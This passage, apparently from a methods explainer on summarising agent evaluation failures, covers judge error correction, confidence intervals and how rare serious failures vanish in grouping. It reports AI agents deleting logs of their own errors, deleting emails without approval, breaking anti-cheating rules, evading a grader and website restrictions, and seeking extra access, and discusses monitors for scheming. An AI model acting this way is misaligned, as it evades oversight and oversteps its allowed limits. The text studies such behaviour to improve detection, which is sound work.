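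The prompts often ask for general category names. Chirkova and colleagues tell the model to leave out anything that relates only to the current example, such as names and dates. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tell it to prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge", because the category should reflect a skill rather than a subject. This makes sense for comparing many models across many subjects, but a hospital testing a medical assistant would probably want to know that the errors were about anatomy.

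They also publish a case that can be traced from the judge's summary to the top of their hierarchy. A model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space, and it answered 166 instead of 48. According to the judge, the model had applied a formula for planes in general position (without special alignments, such as parallel planes) to planes that did have such alignments. The label was "Misapplication of General Position Formula", and the categories above it were "Spatial Geometry Error", then "Formula Misapplication Error", and finally "Computation Error".

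A developer who sees only "Computation Error" might give the model a calculator, which wouldn't correct a false assumption about the planes. The judge's summary also seems incomplete. For nine planes in general position, the formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 regions, not 166, so the model probably made a second mistake that the judge didn't mention. A reader can work this out from the numbers in the summary, but not from the label or any of the categories.

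### Atla's comparison of two ways to group

Atla tested how specific the categories were under two of the designs described earlier: one prompt for all the critiques, and clustering embeddings before naming each cluster. It tuned both to produce five to ten clusters. It rated 54.7% of the categories from the single prompt as specific, compared with 87.5% of those from clustering. For example, the single prompt produced a category about "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to an agent that didn't exist from failures to hand over to a support agent.

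The difference is large, but Atla was testing an approach used in its own product, and it doesn't report how many patterns it rated. The ratings came from a language model that Atla had aligned with three human annotators, and that model recognised only about 71% of the patterns it should have. A specific description can also be wrong, and the test did not measure whether the clusters were correct. In Chirkova and colleagues' tests, conventional clustering did worse than language models on that measure.

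The two methods differed in the model's task as well as in the clustering. In the first, the model had to find and describe all the patterns at once, while in the second it saw the members of one cluster and had to describe only those. Some of the gain may have come from this narrower task. If so, an evaluator might get part of the benefit by having a language model sort the judgements and then name each category in a separate call, although Atla didn't test that combination.

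Atla also measured agreement among people who annotated about 50 failed runs with roughly 700 steps. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The annotators agreed strongly on where the errors were (0.865) but hardly at all on which label from a fixed list to give them (0.094). When they wrote free-text critiques and the critiques were sorted into labels afterwards, agreement rose to 0.759.

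This supports keeping the explanation and the label as separate steps. Fixed lists may still work in some cases, since the result could reflect a poor list, and Atla changed both the labels and the way of assigning them. Rahman and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with two model judges and 88 fixed categories in ten families. The judges' agreement on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the exact category. Rahman and colleagues therefore drew their conclusions from the families, which makes the results more reliable but less detailed.

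### How to keep more of the detail

Improvements have to start with the per-item step, because no later step can make up for a poor judgement. Atla's judge caught 55% of failed runs when it read each run in one go, and 72% when it also had notes on every step. With around 14 steps per run, those notes could require 14 extra judgements per run, and many more for long agent runs. Letting the judge report several issues per run takes less compute, because the transcript is by far the longest part of the input and the judge has to read it anyway. However, the grouping step then has more judgements to sort, and the evaluator has to count runs and issues separately.

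Keeping the run's identifier takes almost no effort if a program attaches it, so that the model doesn't have to copy it. A quotation from the transcript takes little space to store, and a program can check that the quoted words appear there. This check catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. Including a 50-token quotation for each of 1,000 judgements would add 50,000 tokens to a grouping prompt that is already long. It's usually better to keep the quotations in a table next to the judgements and show them to the reader, or to the model that names the category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues keep the full analysis attached to each label, which is why the case of the nine planes can still be traced.

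An evaluator can also regroup the judgements within a large category, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do. This adds few model calls, because nearly all of the roughly 7,200 calls in their analysis were for the per-item step. In the running example, a second round could divide the 250 wrong-file failures into those involving similar file names and those where the agent misunderstood the project's structure.

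This works only if the judgements include the difference. If all 250 record only that the agent edited the wrong file, the evaluator has to send those transcripts back to the judge with a narrower question, such as why the agent chose that file. That would cost about a quarter as much as judging all 1,000 failed runs again, if the transcripts are similar in length.

Categories should be named last, once their members are settled. A model can then read the members of each category, or a sample of them, and write the narrowest name that fits them all. This takes one call per category. Clio also shows the model some similar texts from outside the category, which helps to keep the names distinct. However, narrow names are harder to reuse for another model or a later test. Naming also can't repair a bad merge. If the three deleted logs share a category with 40 misplaced files, an accurate name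 will be something like "poor file management", so the evaluator has to split the category before naming it.

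## Why do frequent failures dominate, and what do the counts mean?

Of the 1,000 judgements, 600 are about the step limit, so the report would probably still open with it even if every judgement were in the right category and every category had an accurate name. Prompts, repeated judgements and the order of the list can increase the imbalance. The count of 600 is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on how often the evaluator ran each task and how often the judge was wrong.

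### Prompts that ask for common failures

Some of the emphasis on frequent failures is deliberate. CLEAR prompts the model for recurring issues, and Chirkova and colleagues describe their output as a report of common issue types. A model that leaves out a failure with three cases has followed these instructions. This suits a developer who wants to raise the pass rate, since frequent failures lower it the most.

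CLEAR's dashboard adds to the emphasis on frequent failures by listing each issue with its count and percentage. Yehudai and colleagues write that this list also helps users understand how severe the issues are, but a count doesn't measure how much harm an issue causes.

Published tests of grouping reveal little about this problem. Chirkova and colleagues included at most eight failures per issue in each real dataset, to keep the examples diverse, whereas step-limit failures outnumber deleted-log failures by 200 to 1 in the running example.

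### Repeated judgements

Suppose the 600 step-limit failures come from 30 tasks that the agent failed in all 20 runs. The judge probably describes the 20 failures on each task in similar words, so the grouping call receives 30 sets of near-duplicates. The 600 judgements contain little more information than 30 would, but take up 20 times as much space in the prompt.

Experiments on question answering suggest that repetition influences models. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested how often models changed their initial answer after seeing documents that contradicted it. Several paraphrases of one document changed the answer more often than several different documents did. For one Gemini 2.5 model, the rates were 75.6% and 63.7%. With only one or two documents, different ones had more effect. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes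 related work by Schuster and colleagues, in which repetition could overturn the preference for credible sources in 13 open-weight models.

These models had to answer a single question, whereas a grouping call can return several categories, so the results may not fully apply to grouping. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model will discount repeated versions of the same judgement.

### The order of the list

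If the evaluator exports the runs task by task and the 30 hardest tasks come first, the first 600 judgements in the prompt are all about the step limit. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested how much this kind of ordering matters. They gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short texts, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. Each text was easy to classify on its own.

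The researchers put the same texts in seven orders. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and for two models the gap was about 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle. In 72% of the 222 reasoning texts behind wrong answers, the model mainly discussed items from the start of the list and usually stopped within the first 200. Telling models to consider every item, or to count in groups and add the totals, did not reliably help.

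This test is harsher than most evaluations because the two labels were almost equally common and some orders grouped all of each label together. The step limit accounts for 60% of the judgements and would probably rank first whatever order they came in, but the order is more likely to affect the smaller categories. Chen and colleagues also tested no Claude models and only smaller OpenAI models, so the strongest current models may do better.

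Results from summaries are mixed. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates and measured how well another model could reconstruct each speech from the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. The small models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle, while GPT-5 showed the least bias. Instructing models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias.

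Summarising each speech first, much as a per-item step does, did not significantly reduce the bias in the two Claude models. The bias fell in all five models when they also summarised the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately before writing the final text. This suggests that a per-item step alone may not prevent items in the middle of a list from being underrepresented.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of three news articles were slightly closer to whichever article came first, but the effect was significant on only one of three measures. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that order had no meaningful effect when models summarised people's opinions.

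Order may also affect which categories a model forms. *ClusterFusion* (2025) reports that the order of the examples strongly affected the topics GPT-4o extracted. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had a model regroup a list of 200 cities five times, shuffling the list each time. The new groupings had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.50 to 0.65 with the original. The broad themes recurred, and the paper treats this as robust agreement, but many pairs of cities must have been together in one grouping and apart in another. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

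### Early categories attract later judgements

Order also matters in cumulative grouping, because an early category can absorb later judgements that only roughly fit. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a related system for sorting customer-support tickets at the software company Zendesk. The system starts slowly so that the first batches fill the list of labels with the most common topics, which the model can reuse later. This prevents many near-synonymous labels, but the model may then give a rare ticket an established label instead of creating a new one.

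Oliya and colleagues shuffled the tickets three times and found that the grouping quality hardly changed. *LLM-MemCluster* (2025) reports similar stability over five random orders. But in a random order, a common category nearly always appears before a rare one. In the running example, the chance that a deleted log comes before all 250 wrong-file judgements is 3 in 253, or about 1.2%. In almost every shuffle, a category for file errors would already exist when the first deleted log arrived. So the scores could look stable even if the model misfiled all three logs every time.

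*Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of loop on clusters of similar texts. The loop processes each cluster only once, however many texts the cluster contains, so frequent topics lose much of their advantage. The order of the clusters is still arbitrary.

Another option is to stop passing earlier results forward. Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026), in *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction*, had models look for themes in interviews with 82 people. When ChatGPT 5.2 read each transcript whole, it missed 22.8% of the themes that human researchers had found. It missed 13.6% when it read the transcript in parts, in sequence, with its earlier results in the prompt, and 3.7% when it read the parts independently and combined the results afterwards.

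The same study reports that themes from the early parts dominated less with independent reading, but this measure is hard to interpret. If "early" means the first fifth of a transcript, as the paper suggests, an even spread would give a share of about 0.20. Sequential reading was close to that, at 0.22, while independent reading was well below it, at 0.07.

### Do minority views survive in summaries?

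Summaries of public opinion have a similar problem. Researchers in the deliberation study collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Models summarised the 1,000 opinions on each question, and a small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

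Opinions from people who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions with unusual content, which a program picked out, scored 0.03 and 0.04 lower. For random groups of the same size the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't come from group size alone.

The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). An average can't show whether the summaries represented most minority opinions a little less well or dropped a few completely. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that a summary can suppress minority views even when its overall meaning stays similar.

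Giving every view equal space would be misleading too. One grading prompt in *WARP* (2026), a paper about representing a community's opinions in generated answers, penalises answers that give a 10% minority and a 70% majority equal weight. Likewise, a description of how an agent typically fails should give common failures more space. But an evaluator also has to decide which transcripts to read, and the three cases of deleted logs deserve far more than 0.3% of the reading time.

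### Counting runs and counting tasks

The table below adds task counts to the running example, in which the agent attempted 200 tasks 20 times each. These counts add up to 207 because some tasks had more than one kind of failure.

| Failure | Runs | Share of all runs | Tasks affected | Share of all tasks | Failures per affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of steps | 600 | 15% | 30 | 15% | 20 |
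| Edited the wrong file | 250 | 6.25% | 125 | 62.5% | 2 |
| Broke the output format | 147 | about 3.7% | 49 | 24.5% | 3 |
| Deleted a log of its own error | 3 | 0.075% | 3 | 1.5% | 1 |

The step limit affects the most runs, but editing the wrong file affects the most tasks, more than four times as many as the step limit does.

To find which fix would raise the pass rate most, an evaluator should count runs. Turning every step-limit failure into a success would raise the pass rate from 75% to 90%, while doing the same for wrong-file failures would raise it to only 81.25%. The count also shows how often users would meet each kind of failure, if their tasks resemble those in the test.

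The evaluator should count the tasks in which a failure occurs to find out how much of the agent's work it can affect. The agent cannot do 30 of the tasks, but it occasionally edits the wrong file in most of the others. Someone who needs reliable results might care more about the occasional failure. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) measures reliability with pass^k, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of a task, its estimated chance of succeeding in all of five attempts is only about 55%.

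Task counts depend on the number of runs per task. With one run, the evaluator could expect wrong-file failures in about 12 or 13 tasks, fewer than the 30 with step-limit failures. With five runs, the expected number rises to about 56, while the number of tasks with step-limit failures stays at 30. A report that counts tasks should state how many times the agent attempted each one.

### Why a category's share is not its prevalence

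The step limit accounts for 60% of the judgements but only 15% of the runs, so a report has to state which total it uses. Even the share of all runs may differ from the prevalence, because the judge in the example read only failed runs and would have missed an agent that deleted a log and still passed the task. Allowing the judge only one issue per run can lower the count further.

Judge errors distort the count as well. Suppose a judge checks all 4,000 runs for one particular failure. Let a be the share it flags, p the prevalence, se the judge's recall (its sensitivity), and sp its specificity, the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The flags consist of real cases that the judge found and clean runs that it flagged by mistake:

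a = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (a + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models.

If the judge flags 5% of the runs, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, then p = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. In numbers of runs:

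| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 83 | 9 | 92 |
| Clean runs | 117 | 3,791 | 3,908 |
| All runs | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

More than half of the flags are false, although the judge is right about 97% of the clean runs. There are so many clean runs that the 3% it gets wrong produce more flags than the real cases do. Without the correction, a report would show roughly twice the true prevalence.

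### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

The evaluator has to estimate recall and specificity by comparing the judge with people on a sample of runs. For rare failures, the sample needs many clean runs. If a person labels 100 clean runs and the judge wrongly flags three, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. The corrected prevalence could then be from zero to about 4.9%, even if recall were known exactly. With 2,000 clean runs and 60 false alarms, the range for the corrected prevalence narrows to about 1.4% to 3.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing labels between real failures and clean runs to get a shorter confidence interval.

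Reading the flagged runs may take less work. If a person reads all 200 and confirms 83, dividing 83 by the recall of 0.90 gives about 92 real cases, with no need to estimate specificity. This method still needs an estimate of recall, which takes much more reading because someone has to find real cases that the judge missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when se + sp is close to 1, because the judge then barely distinguishes real cases from clean runs. If the judge in the example had flagged only 2% of the runs, the formula would give a negative prevalence, meaning false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

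*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents with a recall of about 0.2. In one case it flagged nothing, which reveals almost nothing about how common failures were. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, even assuming no false alarms. The paper presents this range only as an illustration, because it measured recall on patterns of failure, while the judge flags single turns of a conversation. To correct a category's share of runs, an evaluator should measure recall and specificity on runs too, and for the whole pipeline, including the grouping step.

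*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method called PPI++. It starts with the share of failures that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it by how much the judge's flagged share differs between the full data and that sample:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in all runs − judge's share in the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge is more useful. Suppose people find the failure in 3% of a random sample, and the judge flags 6% of the same sample but 5% of all runs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3% + (5% − 6%) = 2%. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate stays at 3%. PPI++ needs human labels for the agent under test. The older correction can in principle reuse the judge's recall and specificity from another agent, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

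### Confidence intervals when runs share a task

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independent cases, but 20 attempts at one task are not independent. The agent hit the step limit on every attempt at 30 tasks and never on the other 170, so the repeated runs added almost no information about how often it would hit the limit on new tasks. Treating each task as one case gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% for the share of runs that hit the limit. Treating all 4,000 runs as independent gives about 13.9% to 16.1%, and the task-level interval is about 4.5 times as wide.

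*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* calculates its intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which keeps runs of the same task together. The study has 15 tasks with five runs each. A program draws 15 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the pass rate from all five runs of each task drawn. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the spread of the results as the interval. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the runs as independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases where clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

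Treating runs as independent can make the interval too wide as well as too narrow. The wrong-file failures are spread very evenly, with two in each of 125 tasks, so the interval based on tasks (±0.67 percentage points) is slightly narrower than the one based on runs (±0.75). *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found errors of about a factor of two in both directions on a coding benchmark. Repeating the runs could narrow the correct intervals there by at most 23%, so adding tasks will often improve precision more.

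*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in simulations with small sets of tasks, the standard formula for clustered data also gave unreliable intervals, while a Bayesian model of the differences between tasks did better.

An evaluator can combine the bootstrap with the correction for judge errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled whole papers, varied the recall and specificity to reflect the small number of pairs with known answers, and applied the correction. This assumes that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. That assumption would be doubtful for agent transcripts, since a judge may miss more in long runs than in short ones.

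### Duplicates, weights and severity

An evaluator can remove much of the repetition before the grouping step. If a program keeps one judgement for each kind of failure within a task, with the count and run numbers attached, the 1,000 judgements shrink to 207. The program should merge only judgements that are nearly identical. If it kept one judgement per task regardless of content, it could discard the judgement that the agent deleted a log in one run and keep only the judgement that it edited the wrong file in another.

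A balanced sample can also help. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that classifies opinions by topic, sentiment and other features, then picks a small balanced set for the model to summarise. The balanced set covered more topics than a random sample. It doesn't show how common each category is, so the counts still have to come from the full table.

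If some tasks have more runs than others, the evaluator should calculate the failure rate within each task and then average the rates, so that every task has the same weight. In the running example, every task has 20 runs, so the shares of all runs already weight the tasks equally. But in the shares of failed runs, a task that failed 20 times counts ten times as much as one that failed twice.

Severity should have its own column next to the counts. The judge should rate it in the per-item step, when it still has the transcript. Multiplying frequency by severity to get a single risk score could easily let the most common failures dominate again. The three deleted-log cases would outrank the 600 step-limit failures only if a deleted log counted as more than 200 times as severe. With separate columns, readers can sort by severity and see the deleted logs first.

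## How can a rare but serious failure disappear?

A severity column helps only if the deleted logs reach the table. A failure has to pass through six stages between the agent's run and the reader, and if it is lost at any of them, the loss is usually permanent.

| Stage | How the deleted logs could get lost |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The evaluator judges only some of the runs |
| Judging | The judge overlooks the deletion or reports a different problem |
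| Score filter | The pipeline sets aside runs whose score is good enough |
| Grouping input | The grouping call receives only some of the judgements |
| Category | The model puts the judgement under "poor file management" |
| Final report | The report describes only the largest categories |

### How the losses add up

In the earlier example, a random sample of 150 judgements had a 61% chance of missing all three deleted logs. If the pipeline forms its categories from 200 of the 1,000 judgements instead, the chance is still

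(800/1,000) × (799/999) × (798/998) ≈ 0.51

A pipeline with a perfect judge would therefore miss the failure about half the time. If the judge also has a 0.2 chance of overlooking each deletion, each deletion has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of reaching the grouping call. The chance that none of them reaches it is about (1 − 0.16)³, or 0.59.

In the remaining 41% of cases, the grouping call usually receives 200 judgements, only one of which is about a deleted log. If the model gave that judgement its own category or mentioned it by name half the time, which is only a guess, readers would learn about the failure from about one report in five.

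A larger sample helps, but the evaluator would need about 630 of the 1,000 judgements for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. It's simpler to use every judgement, as the cumulative method of Chirkova and colleagues does.

The calculation assumes that the judge's misses are independent. If they are, and all 1,000 judgements go into the grouping step, all three deletions would be lost only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But the judge reads every run with the same prompt, and if that prompt doesn't mention tampering, the judge may overlook all three for the same reason. In the extreme case, where it finds either all three or none, the chance of losing them all is 20%, and running the agent more often wouldn't reduce it.

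### Does the judge notice?

Judges are least consistent on subtle failures. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two judge passes over 600 outputs from compressed models. The passes agreed on 90.3% of the outputs labelled as having no failure, but on only 7.7% of those labelled as doing needless work after reaching the right answer, and on none of those labelled as having an early error that silently spreads through the reasoning. Two people applying the same categories agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.906), so vague definitions are probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Agreement doesn't measure how many real failures the judge catches, but an evaluator who runs the judge once would have no sign that a second run might label these failures differently.

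A summary can also state the opposite of what happened. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177 mmHg, above the study's limit of 140. The model's summary stated that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". The text was fluent and on topic, so a metric that compares wording could still have rated it acceptable. Similarly, if a judge wrongly wrote that an agent had "cleaned up its files correctly", nothing in that statement would reveal the error to the grouping step.

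A score filter can remove a failure that the judge noticed if the score measures something other than harm. For example, CLEAR sets aside answers with a full score, and an agent that deleted a log might well get a full score for completing its task.

### Does a single fact survive a summary?

Some of the best evidence comes from compaction. When an agent's history nearly fills its context window, a model summarises the history, and the agent continues from the summary alone. Researchers can plant one instruction in the history and check whether the summary includes it.

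In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In a larger test, they planted 15 such instructions in long chats, agent runs and research sessions. On average, only 17% survived across all methods. The language models averaged about 23%, while two methods that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost nothing. The models' results varied widely between settings. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions but 6.7% in chats, so a good result on one kind of text may not hold for another.

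On the chats, asking in the prompt to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly raised the share of instructions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for one open model, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. Both still lost more than 60% of the instructions. Using a separate small model to extract constraints kept 90.3% of the instructions in the same chats. The model read each user message on its own and copied any constraints into a list, which a program attached to the summary.

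The lengths of the input and the summary also matter. Wang and colleagues' best results on agent runs were around 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, but no open model kept more than about 36% at 100,000. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, varied the length of the summary instead. A rule's survival rate fell from 88% to 23% as the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15. A one-sentence judgement is often not much longer than 15 words.

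Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary was still missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back, and the same would be true when judgements are summarized recursively. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

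Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and drops prohibitions because it can continue without them.

The percentages probably don't apply to grouping. A planted rule is a side issue in a summary meant to help an agent continue, while a grouping prompt can ask directly for serious failures. Some of Salle and colleagues' agents were also already breaking the rules, which may have made their summaries less likely to repeat those rules. Asking the model to keep a fact helped much less than extracting it in a separate step, and that result is more useful to evaluators than the percentages.

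Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to medical summaries in *OmitEHR*. They report that omissions are now the most common failure in model-written summaries of patient records. They trained a detector on older summaries by clinicians to learn which sentences matter, and it predicted these more accurately than a prompted model judge did. Checking one summary costs $0.03 to $0.13. However, evaluators rarely have an archive of expert summaries to train on, and agent transcripts may cost more to check.

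### Design choices that remove small groups

Some pipelines delete small groups on purpose. Clio keeps a cluster only if it has enough conversations and enough different accounts, because a description of just a few people's conversations could identify them. Tamkin and colleagues switch these thresholds off for safety investigations and restrict access to the results, but they still describe Clio as "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. An evaluator who uses this design on test transcripts should probably remove the thresholds, since simulated users have no privacy to protect.

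*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) sorts 2,000 records into ten clusters and adds random noise to each cluster's size. If the noisy size is below 50, the system releases no keywords or summary for that cluster. A topic that made up 2% of the records, or 40 records, could easily disappear.

Other clustering methods label unusual texts as noise and leave them out of every cluster. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, used such a method on 467 comments from doctors about software that writes their medical notes. It marked 148 comments, nearly a third, as noise, although many clearly concerned patient safety. The researchers then removed 77 comments from clusters unrelated to safety, such as praise and sentence fragments, and ran the method again. They report eight clusters from this second run, which cover all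 390 remaining comments and separate the types of error more clearly.

They also tried to limit the influence of doctors who commented very often. For each one, a program kept only the ten comments closest to the average of that doctor's comments. This didn't make the clusters more coherent, and it would be a poor choice for finding rare failures because it discards the comments that differ most from the rest.

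A fixed number of clusters has a similar effect. Keeping two groups of a and b judgements in one cluster adds

ab/(a + b) × d²

to the total that k-means minimises, where d is the distance between the centres of the two groups. Suppose the evaluator asks for four clusters, and the 600 step-limit judgements come in two slightly different versions of 300 each. Keeping the two versions together adds 150 × d². Keeping the three deleted logs with the 250 wrong-file judgements adds only about 3 × d², with d now the distance between those two groups. K-means would therefore rather split the step-limit failures, unless the deleted logs are at least seven times as far from the wrong-file failures as the two versions are from each other.

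In one comparison, a language model also formed fewer and larger groups than people did. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports 10 themes from a model-based workflow and 19 from people. The model's largest theme contained nearly a third of its codes (short labels for passages of text), while the largest human theme contained about a seventh. The paper suggests that existing themes absorbed new codes, as early categories can in cumulative grouping, but it doesn't test this explanation.

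An "other" category keeps the judgements but can hide them just as well. If it contains 40 judgements, including the three about deleted logs, the report will probably give only the category's size. Forty judgements of two sentences each take less than ten minutes to read, so the evaluator should print them in full.

Limits on the final report can remove rare failures that survived the earlier steps. Dai and colleagues' prompts asked for "recurring themes", with at most two per cluster. Under the same limit, a cluster of 250 wrong-file failures and three deleted logs would get at most two themes, and the deleted logs would appear only if the model used one of those themes for about 1% of the judgements.

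### What does an empty result support?

Suppose a judge checks n independent runs for deleted logs and finds none. If the true rate is p and the judge misses nothing, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 4,000 runs, the 95% upper bound is 0.075%, the same as the rate of deleted logs in the running example. An evaluator who found no deleted logs in 4,000 runs therefore could not rule out a rate that high.

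The bound applies to the rate at which the judge would find cases. If the judge's recall is r, the bound on the true rate rises to about 3/(r × n).

| Recall | 95% upper bound after 4,000 runs with no cases found |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.075% |
| 0.8 | 0.094% |
| 0.2 | 0.375% |

If the recall is unknown, the evaluator can't calculate a bound on the true rate. Repeated runs of the same tasks also weaken the result. If log deletion depends mostly on the task, it is safer to use the number of tasks (200) as n than the number of runs (4,000), and the bound then rises to 1.5% even with perfect recall.

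For the pipeline that samples 200 judgements, r has to include the sampling. With 17 deleted logs among the 1,000 failed runs, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them reached the grouping call. Even if some did, the model might not mention them. The 3/n rule can't be applied to a topic's absence from a written summary, because the rule needs a count of zero from the per-item step. Tamkin and colleagues similarly write that Clio cannot conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent.

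### A separate route for severe failures

The main remedy is to report serious failures without relying on the grouping step, where frequent failures can hide rare ones. A program selects every run whose severity score from the per-item step is above a chosen threshold, and a person reads the transcript of each. The report lists each confirmed case individually, with its run number, even if there is only one. The grouping step still receives all the judgements.

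The judge should score every run, including those that passed the task, and rate the worst action in each run, not the run as a whole. The severity scale needs definitions that fit the test. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, defines what counts as essential separately for scientific articles and hospital records. A scale for coding agents might put deleting evidence near the top and using a wrong file name near the bottom. The harm tiers in Anthropic's hierarchical summarization are similar, but a model assigns them to a batch of summaries.

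Averaging severity scores can hide a rare but serious failure. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. This revealed types of content that the classifiers missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text. But suppose a cluster has 250 wrong-file failures rated 1 and three log deletions rated 5. Its average would be 1.05, too low to appear in Tamkin and colleagues' chart, which left out clusters below 1.75. An evaluator should show the highest score in each category, or the number of scores above a threshold.

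### Monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes rare behaviours it found by monitoring individual completions. The monitoring covered most of the model's internal use, including ordinary work and evaluation runs. In less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model tried to get around a restriction on which websites it could reach during evaluations. A random sample of 1,000 completions would have had less than a 10% chance of including even one such attempt.

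The card also describes single cases. In one, the model tried to get past an automated grader meant to stop it from finishing too early. In two others, earlier versions of the model tried to gain more access than they had been given. If a grouping prompt had asked for recurring issues, the resulting summary could have left out all three.

The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, no deliberate underperformance on evaluations and no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic doesn't give the number of completions or the monitor's recall alongside these results, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often these behaviours occur. Anthropic also found the worst cases from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Claude Mythos Preview, but notes that Opus 4.8 had less internal use before its release. The worst case in a large sample tends to be more serious than the worst in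 a small one, even if both models behave equally well.

Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI has a similar system for its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. Staff reviewed these alerts, about seven a day. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such alerts is below about 3 in 10 million, but bounding the rate of scheming itself would again require knowing the monitor's recall. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported separately, which is a useful check but covers only behaviour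 that people had noticed.

### The cost in false alarms

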